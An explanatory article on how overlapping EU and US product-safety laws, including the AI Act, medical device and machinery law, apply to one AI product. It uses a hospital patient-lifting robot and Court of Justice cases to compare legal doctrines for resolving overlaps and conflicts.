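# Overlapping safety laws for AI products: which law applies and what protection survives

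## When does one AI product fall under several safety laws?

Product-safety law sets the conditions a manufacturer must meet before selling a product and the duties that continue once people use it. Most of these laws cover one kind of product, such as medical devices, toys or lifts, and lawyers call them sectoral. A horizontal law covers one technology or kind of risk in any product where it appears. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is horizontal. The European Commission justifies it on its page *AI Act* by arguing that existing legislation gives some protection but too little against problems specific to AI, such as the difficulty of finding out why a system took a particular action.

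An AI product can fall under several laws at once because each law's scope depends on a different feature. Whether medical device law applies depends on the product's purpose, and whether machinery law applies depends on its construction. Radio law applies to equipment that communicates by radio waves, and the AI Act to software of a certain type. One machine can have all of these features, and it then falls under all of these laws unless a legislator has written an exclusion.

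### How the EU regulates products

Most EU product laws follow a common model, the New Legislative Framework (NLF). Its central idea dates from 1985, when the member states' ministers agreed that EU legislation should set only the essential requirements for a product and leave the technical detail to standards. In 2008 the EU added shared rules on testing bodies, marking and checks after sale. The European Commission calls one of the 2008 acts, Decision 768/2008, a template for future product laws. Its clauses bind manufacturers only when legislators copy them into a particular law or refer to them there. The EU therefore has separate laws with much the same structure, and a manufacturer whose product falls under three of them may have to go through similar steps three times.

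The European Commission explains those steps in *The 'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), its handbook for manufacturers and authorities. The manufacturer begins with a risk analysis, in which it identifies the product's hazards, works out which laws and essential requirements apply, and records its reasoning in the technical documentation. An essential requirement states a result to achieve or a hazard to deal with, but doesn't specify the technical solution. A law might require that a moving arm not trap a person's hand, without setting the arm's speed or the width of the gap.

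Harmonised standards supply that kind of detail. The Commission asks one of three European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write a standard for a given law. Once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows it has a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. Manufacturers may choose another technical solution, but they must then show that it works, often with an outside body checking. The presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers. A standard written for machinery law may leave out some machinery hazards, and following it gives no assurance that a product complies with radio or medical law.

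Standards for AI have been slow to arrive. In the recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, legislators listed late standards among the reasons compliance was more burdensome than they expected. In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to standard-setting across all sectors. The changes aim to cut the average time from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times in *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

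Conformity assessment is the procedure by which the manufacturer shows that the product meets the law. The 2008 template offers eight basic procedures, called modules A to H, and legislators choose among them for each law according to the risk. Under module A the manufacturer does all the checking itself. Under module B a notified body, an independent organisation designated by an EU state, examines the design or a specimen and issues a certificate. The manufacturer must then show that the products it makes match what the body approved. Under module H the notified body assesses the manufacturer's quality system for both design and production. The manufacturer stays responsible for the product whichever module applies.

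At the end of the procedure, the manufacturer affixes a single CE mark, which declares conformity with every applicable law that provides for one. The European Commission describes the mark as an indicator of compliance, not proof. Sometimes the mark is followed by a number identifying a notified body that took part in the production phase. This number can mislead when a product falls under several laws, since some of them may not have required an outside check. After sale, national market surveillance authorities can inspect the product and order its withdrawal or recall. Member states must provide penalties for misuse of the mark, including criminal ones where necessary.

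The framework is under revision, and in November 2025 the Commission opened a consultation on updating it, including the rules on notified bodies (Product Compliance Institute, *Public consultation on updating the New Legislative Framework and EU product rules*, 2025). The consumer organisation BEUC has since published *Towards the EU Product Act*, with recommendations for the European Product Act that it expects to come after the consultation.

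The United States has no common template of this kind. Congress assigns types of product or risk to federal agencies, each with its own procedure. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk and reviews many of them before sale. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) oversees the authorisation of equipment that emits radio-frequency energy. Carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) mainly regulates employers, whose duties include protecting workers from the machines they use.

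### The four parts of a safety guarantee

A safety guarantee has four parts: a requirement that covers the hazard, proof that the product meets it, monitoring after sale, and a sanction or remedy if the product fails. Protection depends on all four. For example, a rule against trapping a patient's hand protects nobody if no one checks the machine. The European Commission makes a similar point with its idea of a "quality chain", in which a product's safety depends on the quality of testing, of the bodies that test, of the authorities that supervise those bodies, and of market surveillance, and a weakness in any of these puts the whole chain at risk.

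Separating the parts of a law matters because two overlapping laws can match on one part and differ on the rest. US workplace law includes both a requirement and a sanction, since OSHA can penalise a hospital that exposes its nurses to a dangerous machine. But workplace law does not require the manufacturer to prove to a regulator that the machine is safe before selling it. Someone who compared only the wording of the requirements could mistake workplace law and medical device law for near substitutes and miss this difference in proof.

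### A hospital robot

One example is a hospital robot that lifts patients out of bed, carries them along a corridor and sets them down in another room. It finds its way with cameras and an AI vision system, and it connects wirelessly to the hospital's network. The table lists the laws that may apply to it and the agencies that may regulate it.

| Law or agency | What brings the robot within its reach | What it chiefly guards against |
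|---|---|---|
| EU: Medical Devices Regulation (EU) 2017/745 | Its medical purpose | Harm to patients, users and others |
| EU: Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC, which Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces in January 2027 | Its powered moving parts | Crushing, collision, electric shock |
| EU: Radio Equipment Directive 2014/53/EU | Its wireless link | Interference, poor use of the radio spectrum, electrical hazards |
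| EU: AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 | Its AI vision system | AI-related harm to health, safety or fundamental rights |
| US: FDA | Its medical purpose | Unsafe or ineffective devices |
| US: FCC | Its radio emissions | Interference |
| US: OSHA | The staff who work beside it | Injury to workers |

Each entry depends on facts about the robot. Whether it has a medical purpose, for example, depends largely on what the manufacturer intends. A robot sold to lift people who cannot move themselves is probably a medical device. The same chassis sold to carry laundry is not, although it is still a machine with a radio and a vision system.

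The AI Act's full requirements apply only to high-risk AI systems. A system that is part of a regulated product is high-risk if it is a safety component of the product (or is the regulated product itself) and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The European Union changed both conditions in 2026. Software that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, but software whose failure would endanger health and safety still does. A program that chooses the quickest corridor for the robot would probably not count, but the vision system that keeps the robot from hitting a wall would. A third-party assessment no longer counts if the product needs it solely for reasons unrelated to health or safety, such as use of the radio spectrum, so the robot's wireless link alone could not make its vision system high-risk. The robot's risk class also matters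 a good deal, because manufacturers of the simplest medical devices generally assess their own products.

### How the laws can overlap

Safety laws usually overlap only in particular requirements, and the same two laws can raise several different problems in one product.

Often the laws deal with different hazards. The robot's radio could disturb an infusion pump in the next bed, and its arm could crush a patient's fingers. Radio law covers the interference and machinery law covers the crushing, and passing the tests for one hazard is no evidence about the other. The European Commission gives a similar example, in which the directives on electromagnetic compatibility and pressure equipment cover phenomena that the low-voltage and machinery directives leave out. Lawyers have several doctrines for choosing between laws, including one that prefers the more specific law, but both laws need to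 apply here because choosing one would leave a hazard with no requirement.

In other overlaps, several laws regulate the same hazard. Suppose the vision system mistakes a glass door for open space and the robot drives a patient into it. Machinery law covers collisions, medical device law covers injury to patients, and the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust. A manufacturer can comply with all three, but the extra work may add little safety, and different authorities may interpret similar wording differently. According to a recital of the 2026 regulation, cited in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, applying the machinery and AI rules together "might lead to overlaps". The regulation therefore moved machinery to the part of the AI Act's Annex I for product laws that must first incorporate the AI requirements themselves.

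When safety laws overlap in this way, it is reasonable to let one give way if the remaining law protects equally well. The EU had already done something similar for electrical hazards. The Machinery Directive covers every hazard that comes from a machine, but for electrical hazards it refers to the safety objectives of the Low Voltage Directive, which then apply alone. Equal protection is hard to judge, because the remaining law might have an equally strict requirement but a weaker check on whether products meet it.

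Two laws truly conflict when no design can satisfy both. For example, they would conflict if one required the robot to stop whenever it lost its wireless link and the other required it never to leave a patient stranded in a corridor. More testing or a bigger budget would not help the manufacturer. A rule that the stricter requirement prevails would not help either, because each is stricter about a different risk. Someone with authority has to rank the two requirements or write an exception.

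The AI Act and EU data protection law come close to conflicting over bias checks. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for harmful bias in their data. To check whether a robot's cameras detect patients of every ethnic background equally well, a provider may need records of ethnic origin, which data protection law generally forbids it to process. The AI Act has always contained an exception for such checks, and in 2026 the European Union moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to more kinds of AI system. The provider may use the sensitive data only where strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also keep the data secure, share them with no one else and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Both laws still apply, but the exception relaxes the ban on processing sensitive data, and its conditions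 limit how providers can check for bias.

Duplicated proof is a separate problem, in which the laws agree but the manufacturer has to prove compliance twice. The manufacturer drives the robot at a test dummy, records the stopping distance and puts the result in its medical device file, then has to present the same evidence in another form for the AI Act. Both requirements can stay, because one test and one file would be enough if both sets of assessors accepted them.

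The European Union took some steps in 2026 to reduce repeated work. An organisation that wants to become a notified body for both the AI Act and a product law, such as the one on medical devices, can file a single application and go through a single assessment if the product law provides for this. A hospital or other user that must assess an AI system's effect on fundamental rights may refer to the relevant parts of its data protection assessment instead of writing them again. The notified bodies' own tests are harder to merge. The European Commission allows a notified body to take account of the manufacturer's test results if the body accepts full responsibility for them, but it must still carry out further tests under the procedure that applies. One reason to keep some of this repetition is that a second laboratory may catch an error that the first one missed.

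## What rules can decide which law applies?

When two safety laws cover one product, the manufacturer may have to follow one of them, both, or parts of each. Often a clause in one of the laws settles this. Where none does, courts and authorities turn to general doctrines, most of them much older than product-safety law. Several of these doctrines apply only when the two laws conflict, so the outcome can depend on what lawyers count as a conflict.

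### What counts as a conflict

International lawyers have had to think hard about this question because they work with more than 50,000 registered treaties and no common legislature. In 2002 the International Law Commission, a UN body that works on codifying international law, set up a study group on the problem. *Fragmentation of International Law* (Koskenniemi, 2006), the group's report, completed by its chairman, distinguishes two meanings of conflict. In the strict sense, two rules conflict if a party can obey one only by breaking the other. In the wide sense, which the report adopts, they conflict whenever they suggest different ways of dealing with a problem.

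Suppose one law requires the hospital robot to stop within 50 centimetres of detecting a person and another requires it to stop within 30. A robot that stops within 30 centimetres obeys both, so the laws conflict only in the wide sense. A lawyer who uses that sense has a reason to apply one law and set the other aside.

Koskenniemi rejected some lawyers' view that rules can conflict only if they deal with the same subject, because the subject depends on who describes it. An insurer would say a treaty on shipping chemicals is about transport, while an environmental group would say it is about pollution. Similarly, a robot that fails to detect a patient can be described as a medical, machinery or AI problem. Whether the laws conflict should depend on whether they give incompatible results on the same facts, not on which label is used.

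The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has taken a narrow view of conflict between laws in a case about mobile phones. Two Italian operators sold SIM cards with internet and voicemail services already switched on, without properly telling customers about the services or their cost. In 2012 Italy's competition authority fined Wind €200,000 and Vodafone €250,000 under the general law on unfair commercial practices. A regional court annulled the fines, reasoning that telecoms law was more specific and had its own regulator. The EU directive behind the general law lets more specific EU rules prevail only "in the case of conflict". Italy's Council of State asked the CJEU whether conflict required a radical contradiction or only that telecoms law had different rules for its sector.

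In *Wind Tre* (2018), the CJEU held that a conflict "goes beyond a mere disparity or simple difference" and exists only where the specific rules impose obligations that are incompatible with the general ones and leave the trader no margin for discretion. The Italian court had also asked whether the more specific law prevails as a whole system or provision by provision. The CJEU did not answer this in the abstract, but looked for a telecoms provision that regulated the practice at issue. It found rules on what a contract must contain but none on charging people for services they had not ordered. One of the telecoms directives was also expressly "without prejudice" to EU consumer law. The CJEU therefore found no conflict, and EU law did not stop Italy from applying the general rules.

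The same Italian authority fined the supermarket chain Lidl €1 million in 2019 over pasta whose packaging stressed its Italian origin, although much of the wheat came from elsewhere. Lidl argued that only the EU's food information regulation applied, for which the Italian penalty ran from €3,000 to €24,000. In *Lidl Italia Srl v Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato* (2026), the CJEU agreed that the food rules were more specific but found no conflict with the general rules, because a trader can comply with both and they penalise different aspects of the same conduct. The requirements were broadly similar, so applying only the food rules would mainly have made Lidl's fine more than forty times smaller. The CJEU also held, however, that a practice that meets all the specific requirements may not, in principle, be prohibited under the general ones.

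*Concurrence in European Private Law* (de Graaff, 2020) describes a real conflict between laws in a dispute over vacuum cleaners. Dyson complained that its competitor BSH should have told consumers how it tested its machines' efficiency. EU energy-labelling law contained an exhaustive list of what sellers had to tell consumers, and test conditions were not on it. The Court of Justice held that general consumer law could not add to the list.

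All these judgments interpret one clause in consumer law. A court applying machinery or AI law would start from the wording of that law, though it might well borrow their reasoning.

### The more specific law prevails

The Latin name of this doctrine is *lex specialis derogat legi generali*, and Koskenniemi traces it to the Roman jurist Papinian. US courts have a similar canon for interpreting statutes. The International Law Commission's *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006), which contains the study group's short conclusions, gives priority to the more specific norm when two or more deal with the same subject matter. The Commission as a whole only "took note" of these conclusions and commended them to the UN General Assembly, according to the blog post *ILC Report on “Fragmentation” is Out and Favors Close WTO-International Law Link* (2006), so they are influential guidance, not binding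 law.

The study group's reasons for the preference were that a special rule is more concrete, often takes better account of the circumstances, and may be fairer and closer to what the parties intended. None of these reasons concerns strictness, and a special rule takes priority under the doctrine even if it is weak.

A general rule normally stays in force when a special rule takes priority over it. According to the International Law Commission, the general law still guides the interpretation of the special law and applies in full to anything the special law does not cover. The International Court of Justice reasoned this way in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. It said that the human right not to be arbitrarily deprived of life continues in wartime, but that the law of armed conflict determines whether a killing is arbitrary. By analogy, an AI law's requirement that the robot's vision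 be accurate could stay in force while medical device law determined how accurate it must be.

The study group also listed reasons to apply the general law instead of the special one, such as that the special law might frustrate the general law's purpose or harm third parties whom the general law benefits. Its members had treaties between states in mind, but the second reason fits safety law well, because manufacturers and authorities argue over which law applies while patients bear the consequences.

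It is often unclear which law is more specific. Medical device law covers a narrower range of products than the AI Act, but the AI Act covers a narrower range of technology. De Graaff describes the same difficulty in a copyright case. EU law has one exception for copying on paper by any user and another for private copying by individuals on any medium. Each is narrower than the other in one respect, so neither is more specific overall, and the Court of Justice applied both.

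Lawyers who agree on which law is special may still disagree about how much of the general law it displaces. In whole-law lex specialis, the special law replaces the general one for the entire product. The nearest equivalent in international law is the "self-contained regime". The International Court of Justice applied this term to diplomatic law in its 1980 judgment on the American diplomats held hostage in Tehran, because that law sets out both the host state's duties and the means it may use if diplomats abuse their privileges. On this reasoning, a safety law could completely replace another only if it had its own requirements, proof, monitoring and sanctions. Even then, the International Law Commission would let the general law fill gaps and apply again if the special regime failed.

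In the other version, which can be called hazard-by-hazard lex specialis, the special law prevails only for the hazards it addresses, and the general law governs the rest. This is closer to the study group's rule on gaps and to the CJEU's search for individual provisions in the SIM card case. However, if medical device law has no rule on bias, for example, it can be unclear whether the legislators overlooked bias or decided against a rule. In the vacuum cleaner case, the list was exhaustive, so its omission of test conditions settled the matter.

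### The later law prevails

Under the doctrine of *lex posterior derogat legi priori*, a newer law displaces an older one, since legislators who adopt a new rule presumably mean to replace any inconsistent old rule. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 treaty that governs other treaties, contains a version of this doctrine. If two treaties on the same subject have the same parties, only the parts of the earlier treaty that are compatible with the later one still apply.

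The International Law Commission considers the rule that a later law prevails over an earlier one strongest when the two laws have similar objectives or belong to linked institutions. When they belong to different regimes, their dates do not necessarily create any presumption about which prevails, and states should try to carry out both sets of obligations as far as possible. That caution seems right for product safety, because a law's date is a poor guide to how well it deals with a hazard. The EU's medical devices regulation dates from 2017 and the AI Act from 2024. If legislators amended the medical rules next year, a court that went by date would have to decide whether those rules had become the later law, although nobody voting on the amendment may have thought about AI.

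The rule that the later law prevails can also conflict with lex specialis, the rule that the more specific law prevails. The AI Act is the later law, but medical device law is arguably more specific. A traditional maxim holds that a later general law does not displace an earlier special one, but the study group declined to rank the two rules and said the choice depends on context.

### Exclusion by scope clause

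Legislators can spare the courts this work by stating in a law what it does not cover. A product is then excluded if it fits the wording of the exclusion, and no one has to show a conflict. Legislators can also declare that a law is "without prejudice" to others, which keeps those others in force. De Graaff found that the Court of Justice gives such statements decisive weight.

The Court also reads exclusions closely. A Spanish buyer wanted to cancel a timeshare contract under an EU directive on doorstep selling. The directive excluded contracts for rights in immovable property, but the Court held that the exclusion did not cover a timeshare, which also includes separate services. An exclusion in one law also does not carry over to another. Visys, a laser technology company, had used the name of its competitor BEST in a web address. The EU's e-commerce directive did not treat a domain name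 as commercial communication, but the Court still applied the directive on misleading advertising to the domain name.

A scope clause is predictable, but it usually exempts a product from the whole law. If legislators exclude medical devices from an AI law because they assume that medical law deals with AI, and medical law has no rule on bias, then no law requires the manufacturer to check for bias. The exclusion also removes the AI law's requirements for proof and monitoring, and its sanctions, for every other AI hazard. The boundary can be odd too, since a robot that carries laundry would stay under the AI law, but one with the same chassis that carries patients would not.

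### Cumulative application

Under cumulative application, every law whose conditions are met applies. De Graaff concludes that this is the starting point in EU private law, and that one rule limits another only where the legislature intended it to. In one case, a German couple wanted to cancel a property loan under the doorstep-selling directive. The German government objected that the more specific consumer credit directive gave them no such right. The Court of Justice held that the doorstep-selling rules applied, because nothing in the credit directive showed an intention to limit them.

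International tribunals have reasoned similarly. In a dispute over southern bluefin tuna, Japan argued that a 1993 fishing convention applied instead of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea because it was later and more specific. As Koskenniemi reports, the arbitrators held in 2000 that both applied, since a single act can breach more than one treaty.

One drawback is that overlapping laws can come to be interpreted differently even when their wording matches. When Ireland challenged the operation of the MOX nuclear plant at Sellafield in England, three sets of rules appeared to govern the facts. An international tribunal observed that similar or identical rights under different treaties exist separately, and that differences in context and purpose may lead to different results. A robot manufacturer could likewise face two authorities that interpret the word "accurate" differently,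 each correctly under its own law.

Cumulation also fails when the results are incompatible. De Graaff gives the example of a buyer who cannot both end a contract and insist on its performance, and so must choose. That solution works in contract law because the rules protect the person who chooses. In safety law the manufacturer would choose, although the rules protect patients and staff.

### Maximum assurance

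Maximum assurance means that, for each hazard, the stricter of the applicable requirements governs. It is not an established legal term, but similar rules exist in law. The EU treaties provide that directives protecting workers may set only minimum requirements, and that member states may keep or introduce more stringent protection. Under the working time directive, for example, a country may give workers more favourable terms than the directive requires. German labour law has the *Günstigkeitsprinzip*, or favourability principle, under which an employment contract may depart from a collective agreement to the worker's benefit.

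In these examples the lawmaker has said which direction counts as more protective and which law is the floor. Two product laws of equal rank usually have no such instruction. EU law doesn't always favour the stricter rule. The EU's 1985 directive on liability for defective products excluded the first €500 of damage to property, and the Court of Justice held that France could not abolish this threshold because the directive harmonised the matter completely.

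To apply maximum assurance, a lawyer lists the requirements for a hazard, ranks them by strictness and takes the strictest. The ranking can fail because two requirements may protect people in ways that no one can compare for strictness.

### Equivalence clauses

An equivalence clause sets aside a requirement of one law where another law protects at least as well. The AI Act contains one. The exact effect of such a clause depends on its wording. An equivalence clause differs from a scope clause because it requires comparing the protection under the two laws, and from lex specialis because it should not let a weaker rule displace a stronger one.

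The result of the comparison depends on what is compared. In the Lidl case, the food rules and the general consumer rules imposed broadly similar obligations, so someone who compared only the obligations could have called the two laws equivalent and missed the difference between a maximum fine of €24,000 and an actual fine of €1 million. A drafter also has to settle who makes the comparison, since a manufacturer has an interest in finding the lighter law good enough. If legislators later relax one of the two laws, an old finding of equivalence may no longer be true.

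### The hospital robot under each doctrine

A simplified version of the hospital robot example shows how much the results differ. Suppose one sectoral law and one AI law cover the robot, and each law has a score from 0 to 3 for how strict it is about each hazard. A score of 0 means no requirement, 1 a vague duty, 2 a definite requirement and 3 a demanding one. The scores are invented and describe no real law. They cover only the requirement, not proof, monitoring or sanctions.

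| Hazard | Sectoral law | AI law | Whole-law lex specialis | Hazard-by-hazard lex specialis | Maximum assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crushing by the arm | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Misdetection of a person or obstacle | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Tampering with the software | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Bias between groups of patients | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Electric shock | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If lex specialis applies to whole laws and the sectoral law is the special one, the scores are the same as the sectoral law's. Protection against crushing and shock remains, but a vague duty replaces the AI law's demanding rule on misdetection, and no rule covers bias. A scope clause that excluded the product from the AI law would have the same effect. If a court let the AI law replace the sectoral law entirely because it was newer, the scores would be 0, 3, 2, 2 and 0, and no rule would require the arm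 to avoid crushing people. That is a good reason for the later-law doctrine to remove only incompatible provisions.

Hazard-by-hazard lex specialis restores the AI law's rule on bias, because the sectoral law has none. It does not help with misdetection or tampering, where the sectoral law has a weak rule. A weak sectoral rule therefore leaves less protection than no sectoral rule. If the sectoral law did not mention misdetection, the AI law would apply, with a score of 3. If a legislator added a vague sentence about bias to the sectoral law, protection would fall from 2 to 1.

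The result also depends on how lawyers categorize the hazards. Suppose the robot's cameras often miss patients with darker skin. One lawyer could call that bias, so the AI law's score of 2 would govern. Another could call it a form of misdetection, which the sectoral law already covers with a score of 1.

Maximum assurance takes the higher score in every row. An equivalence clause gives the same result if the assessor compares the laws one hazard at a time and scores them correctly. It can go badly wrong if the assessor compares the laws as wholes. The sectoral scores add up to 8 and the AI scores to 7, so the sectoral law would seem at least as protective and the AI law would no longer apply, again leaving scores of 3, 1, 1, 0 and 3. Adding the scores makes little sense because strict rules on electric shock don't protect a patient whom the cameras fail to detect.

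Cumulative application gives the same result as maximum assurance only when both requirements lie on one scale, so that a product that meets a higher level also meets every lower one. If one law requires a level of protection of at least *a* and the other at least *b*, the robot satisfies both exactly when its level is at least the larger of *a* and *b*. The stopping distances of 50 and 30 centimetres are an example, with a shorter distance counting as a higher level.

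Many requirements can't be ranked on a common scale. Suppose that, to guard against misdetection, the sectoral law requires a nurse to confirm the patient's position before each lift, while the AI law strictly limits the vision system's error rate. A robot can meet the error limit with no nurse in the room. Cumulative application would keep both safeguards, but maximum assurance would keep only the rule with the higher score and drop the nurse's check. Comparison is harder still when the laws have different aims, because there is no obvious scale for comparing a rule against discrimination with a rule against physical injury. Lasmar Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, describe the act as a hybrid of two traditions, product safety and the protection of fundamental rights, and warn that the combination can fail.

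Sometimes the requirements are incompatible, as when one law requires the robot to stop if it loses its wireless link and another forbids it to leave a patient stranded. Under cumulative application, the manufacturer must break one of the laws, and maximum assurance cannot resolve the conflict either. Lex specialis would at least produce an answer, but it would select the more specific law regardless of which outcome is more dangerous to patients.

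## How do EU product laws apply together by default?

EU product laws apply cumulatively by default. A manufacturer may sell a product only if it complies with every applicable harmonisation act, a law that sets common conditions for selling a kind of product in all member states, and must complete the conformity assessment that each act requires. The European Commission states this general rule in section 2.7 of the Blue Guide, then describes several ways in which one act can take precedence over another.

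### What the Blue Guide advises

Scope clauses prevent some overlaps. Electrical equipment for medical purposes falls outside the Low Voltage Directive because medical device law covers it. A lift that connects to a machine and only gives access to a workplace falls under machinery law, not lifts law.

Legislators can also copy one law's requirements into another. The Radio Equipment Directive contains the essential requirements of the directives on low voltage and electromagnetic compatibility, so the maker of a baby monitor can meet the requirements on electric shock and interference under radio law alone. A copied requirement still applies, and it can cover more products than before. The 1999 radio directive copied the low-voltage safety objectives "with no voltage limit applying", which extended them to battery-powered handsets whose voltage was too low for the original law to cover.

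Where legislators have done neither, the Commission suggests that preferring the more specific act "might" resolve the overlap. Deciding which legislation applies usually takes a risk analysis of the product, and sometimes an analysis of its intended purpose. The manufacturer may use harmonised standards to help specify the hazards. Preferring the more specific act is an option only where the two laws cover the same matters, so both apply if their requirements are complementary.

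This procedure gives the manufacturer considerable influence over its own obligations, because the analysis starts from the use the manufacturer defines. The Commission limits that influence somewhat. Authorities check a product for its intended purpose and for any use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". The robot's maker should therefore expect nurses to use it for heavy boxes as well as patients. But authorities normally check products only after sale, and if the manufacturer assesses a product alone, nobody outside the company has to see the analysis before then.

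The Blue Guide has no legal force. According to the Commission, only the text of each act is binding, only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of that text, and the Commission may take a different position in court from the one in its guide. The law firm Noerr, in *EU's new Blue Guide* (2022), complained that the guide is of limited use where it repeats the legislation and that elsewhere the Commission's interpretations stretch legal definitions beyond their wording. A manufacturer that ignores a law based only on section 2.7 therefore takes a risk, and is much safer if it can point to a clause in the legislation.

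### Clauses that displace a law hazard by hazard

One such clause is Article 9 of the European Union's machinery regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It applies to machines whose risks are "wholly or partly covered" by more specific EU product legislation. The machinery regulation then ceases to apply, but only "to the extent that that specific Union legislation covers such risks".

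This is lex specialis applied hazard by hazard. A more specific rule on electric shock would displace the machinery requirement on shock but leave the requirement on crushing in place. Under Article 9, all that matters is whether the specific law covers the risk, so a vague rule could displace a demanding one, as in the invented scores for the hospital robot. A court might hold that a vague rule does not "cover" the risk, but the regulation does not define "cover".

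The recitals give an example in which no law displaces another. A machine with Wi-Fi may present risks that machinery law does not address, so those risks are left to other laws. Similarly, machinery manufacturers must protect the safety of their products against malicious third parties, but other EU cybersecurity laws can still apply to the same machine.

Unlike Article 9, the exclusions in Article 2 of the same regulation mostly remove whole products from its scope. Legislators excluded weapons, for example, to avoid "legislating twice on the same product". They also excluded household appliances that fall under low-voltage or radio law. A domestic washing machine is therefore outside the machinery regulation despite its spinning drum. It stays outside if the maker adds Wi-Fi, although radio law then applies instead of low-voltage law.

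Some exclusions are narrower. The exclusion for aeronautical products applies only "insofar as" aviation law covers the relevant machinery requirements. E-scooters that need no EU type approval come under machinery law except for the risks of travelling on public roads. For example, the regulation covers the risk of catching a finger in the scooter's folding hinge, but not the risk of colliding with a car.

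Article 9 only partly determines which laws apply to the hospital robot. Medical device law has its own clause on devices that are also machines. The EU has also moved machinery to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so AI requirements will apply to machines through machinery law.

The other main displacement clause is Article 2 of the General Product Safety Regulation, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which requires consumer products to be safe. Where EU law already imposes specific safety requirements on a product, the regulation applies "only to those aspects and risks or categories of risks" that those requirements do not cover.

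The Commission describes the regulation as a "safety net" in its *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025). It gives the example of a low-voltage device that can learn by itself. An electric blanket, for instance, might learn a sleeper's habits and adjust its heat overnight. Low-voltage law would cover electric shock, and the general regulation would cover the learned behaviour if low-voltage law did not. The regulation lists a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" among the factors for judging safety. It also applies to software, including chatbots, and to low-risk AI products. The Commission interprets health under the regulation to include mental health, so a product's design should not cause depression, anxiety or poor sleep.

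The general regulation applies only in part to a product under harmonisation legislation. Its general safety requirement covers only the risks that legislation leaves out, and its section on manufacturers' main duties does not apply to the product at all. That section requires manufacturers to carry out an internal risk analysis, draw up technical documentation and keep it for ten years. The blanket's maker must still make sure that the learned behaviour is safe, but the general regulation does not require documentation to show it. Low-voltage law requires its own technical documentation, which need not address hazards outside that law. Some monitoring and remedies under the general regulation still apply: the rules on reporting accidents, the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous products, and consumers' rights to information and a remedy.

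The general regulation also covers only consumer products, meaning those intended for consumers or likely to reach them under foreseeable conditions. The hospital robot is a doubtful case because nurses operate it. However, the Commission counts some passive use during a service as consumer use, such as when a salon applies cosmetics to a customer, and a lawyer could argue that a patient held by the robot is in the same position. A robot that moves pallets in a closed warehouse has no consumer near it, so the general regulation would not fill a gap in machinery law.

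### One declaration, one mark and several authorities

At the end of the conformity assessments, the manufacturer signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for the product's compliance. Under the EU's 2008 template, a product that falls under several acts gets a single declaration naming all of them, which can be a file of separate declarations. This saves some paperwork and gives outsiders a quick way to check the risk analysis. If the robot's declaration does not name machinery law, an inspector can ask why before anyone tests the arm.

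The CE marking is a shorter form of a similar claim, but it covers only laws that provide for the mark, and the general safety regulation doesn't. The mark on the self-learning blanket would therefore be a claim about shock and the other hazards that low-voltage law covers, not about what the blanket learns.

After sale, several authorities may share responsibility for one product. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) lets each member state designate one or more market surveillance authorities. A state with more than one must define their duties clearly and set up ways for them to work together. One authority might then inspect the hospital robot's transmitter and another its arm.

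Passing one inspection may therefore be little evidence that the rest of the product complies. In its *Good Practice for Market Surveillance* (2025), the EU Product Compliance Network, which brings together national authorities, says that an authority may check all the relevant requirements or only some of them. It warns authorities against statements that could look like an endorsement. To avoid repeating work, authorities should look the product up in a shared database called ICSMS before checking it, then record their own checks there, though the network accepts that they can't always log every check on mass-produced goods.

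If an authority in one country decides that a product is non-compliant, authorities elsewhere in the EU must presume the same unless their own investigation shows otherwise. They can also use each other's evidence without further formalities. The presumption applies between countries, but whether the machinery inspectors within one country learn what the radio inspectors found depends on that country's arrangements.

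### Products caught between two regimes

The Court of Justice has decided several cases in which an authority or a competitor wanted a product to meet the stricter of two sets of rules. It has not consistently favoured the stricter set.

In *Lidl Magyarorszag* (2009), Lidl was selling a baby monitor in Hungary. The Belgian manufacturer had attached the CE marking and issued a declaration of conformity. Hungary's communications authority banned sales until Lidl supplied a second declaration under Hungarian law. It treated Lidl as the manufacturer because Lidl had put the monitor on the Hungarian market. The Hungarian court asked whether EU radio law allowed this requirement, and whether the general product safety directive then in force could make a distributor issue such a declaration.

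The Court held that radio law harmonised the matter completely, so Hungary could not demand another declaration. It also held that the general safety directive did not govern who must declare conformity, because radio law had specific rules on this. The general directive could still apply to baby monitors for other obligations, with separate duties for producers and distributors.

The Court ruled against the stricter national rule, but the rule would have added little safety, because it concerned a second document and the Court mentioned no evidence that the monitor was dangerous. A state that thinks a harmonised standard is too weak has to challenge it through the EU procedure. It can also restrict a product for reasons outside the harmonised field, if the restriction is suitable and goes no further than necessary. States also keep some freedom to regulate how products are used. The machinery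 regulation, for example, lets them set rules to protect workers who install or operate a machine, as long as the rules do not require changes to the machine that are incompatible with the regulation.

Prescription software raised a similar problem in France, which required national certification. Philips made a program that compared a patient's data with the drugs a doctor intended to prescribe, to catch interactions and excessive doses. As the news agency Agence Europe reported in *Court says medical prescription support software are medical devices*, the Court held that the program had a specifically medical purpose. It was therefore a medical device and needed the CE marking, even though it did not act directly on the human body. Once it had the marking, France could not require a further certification for the same function.

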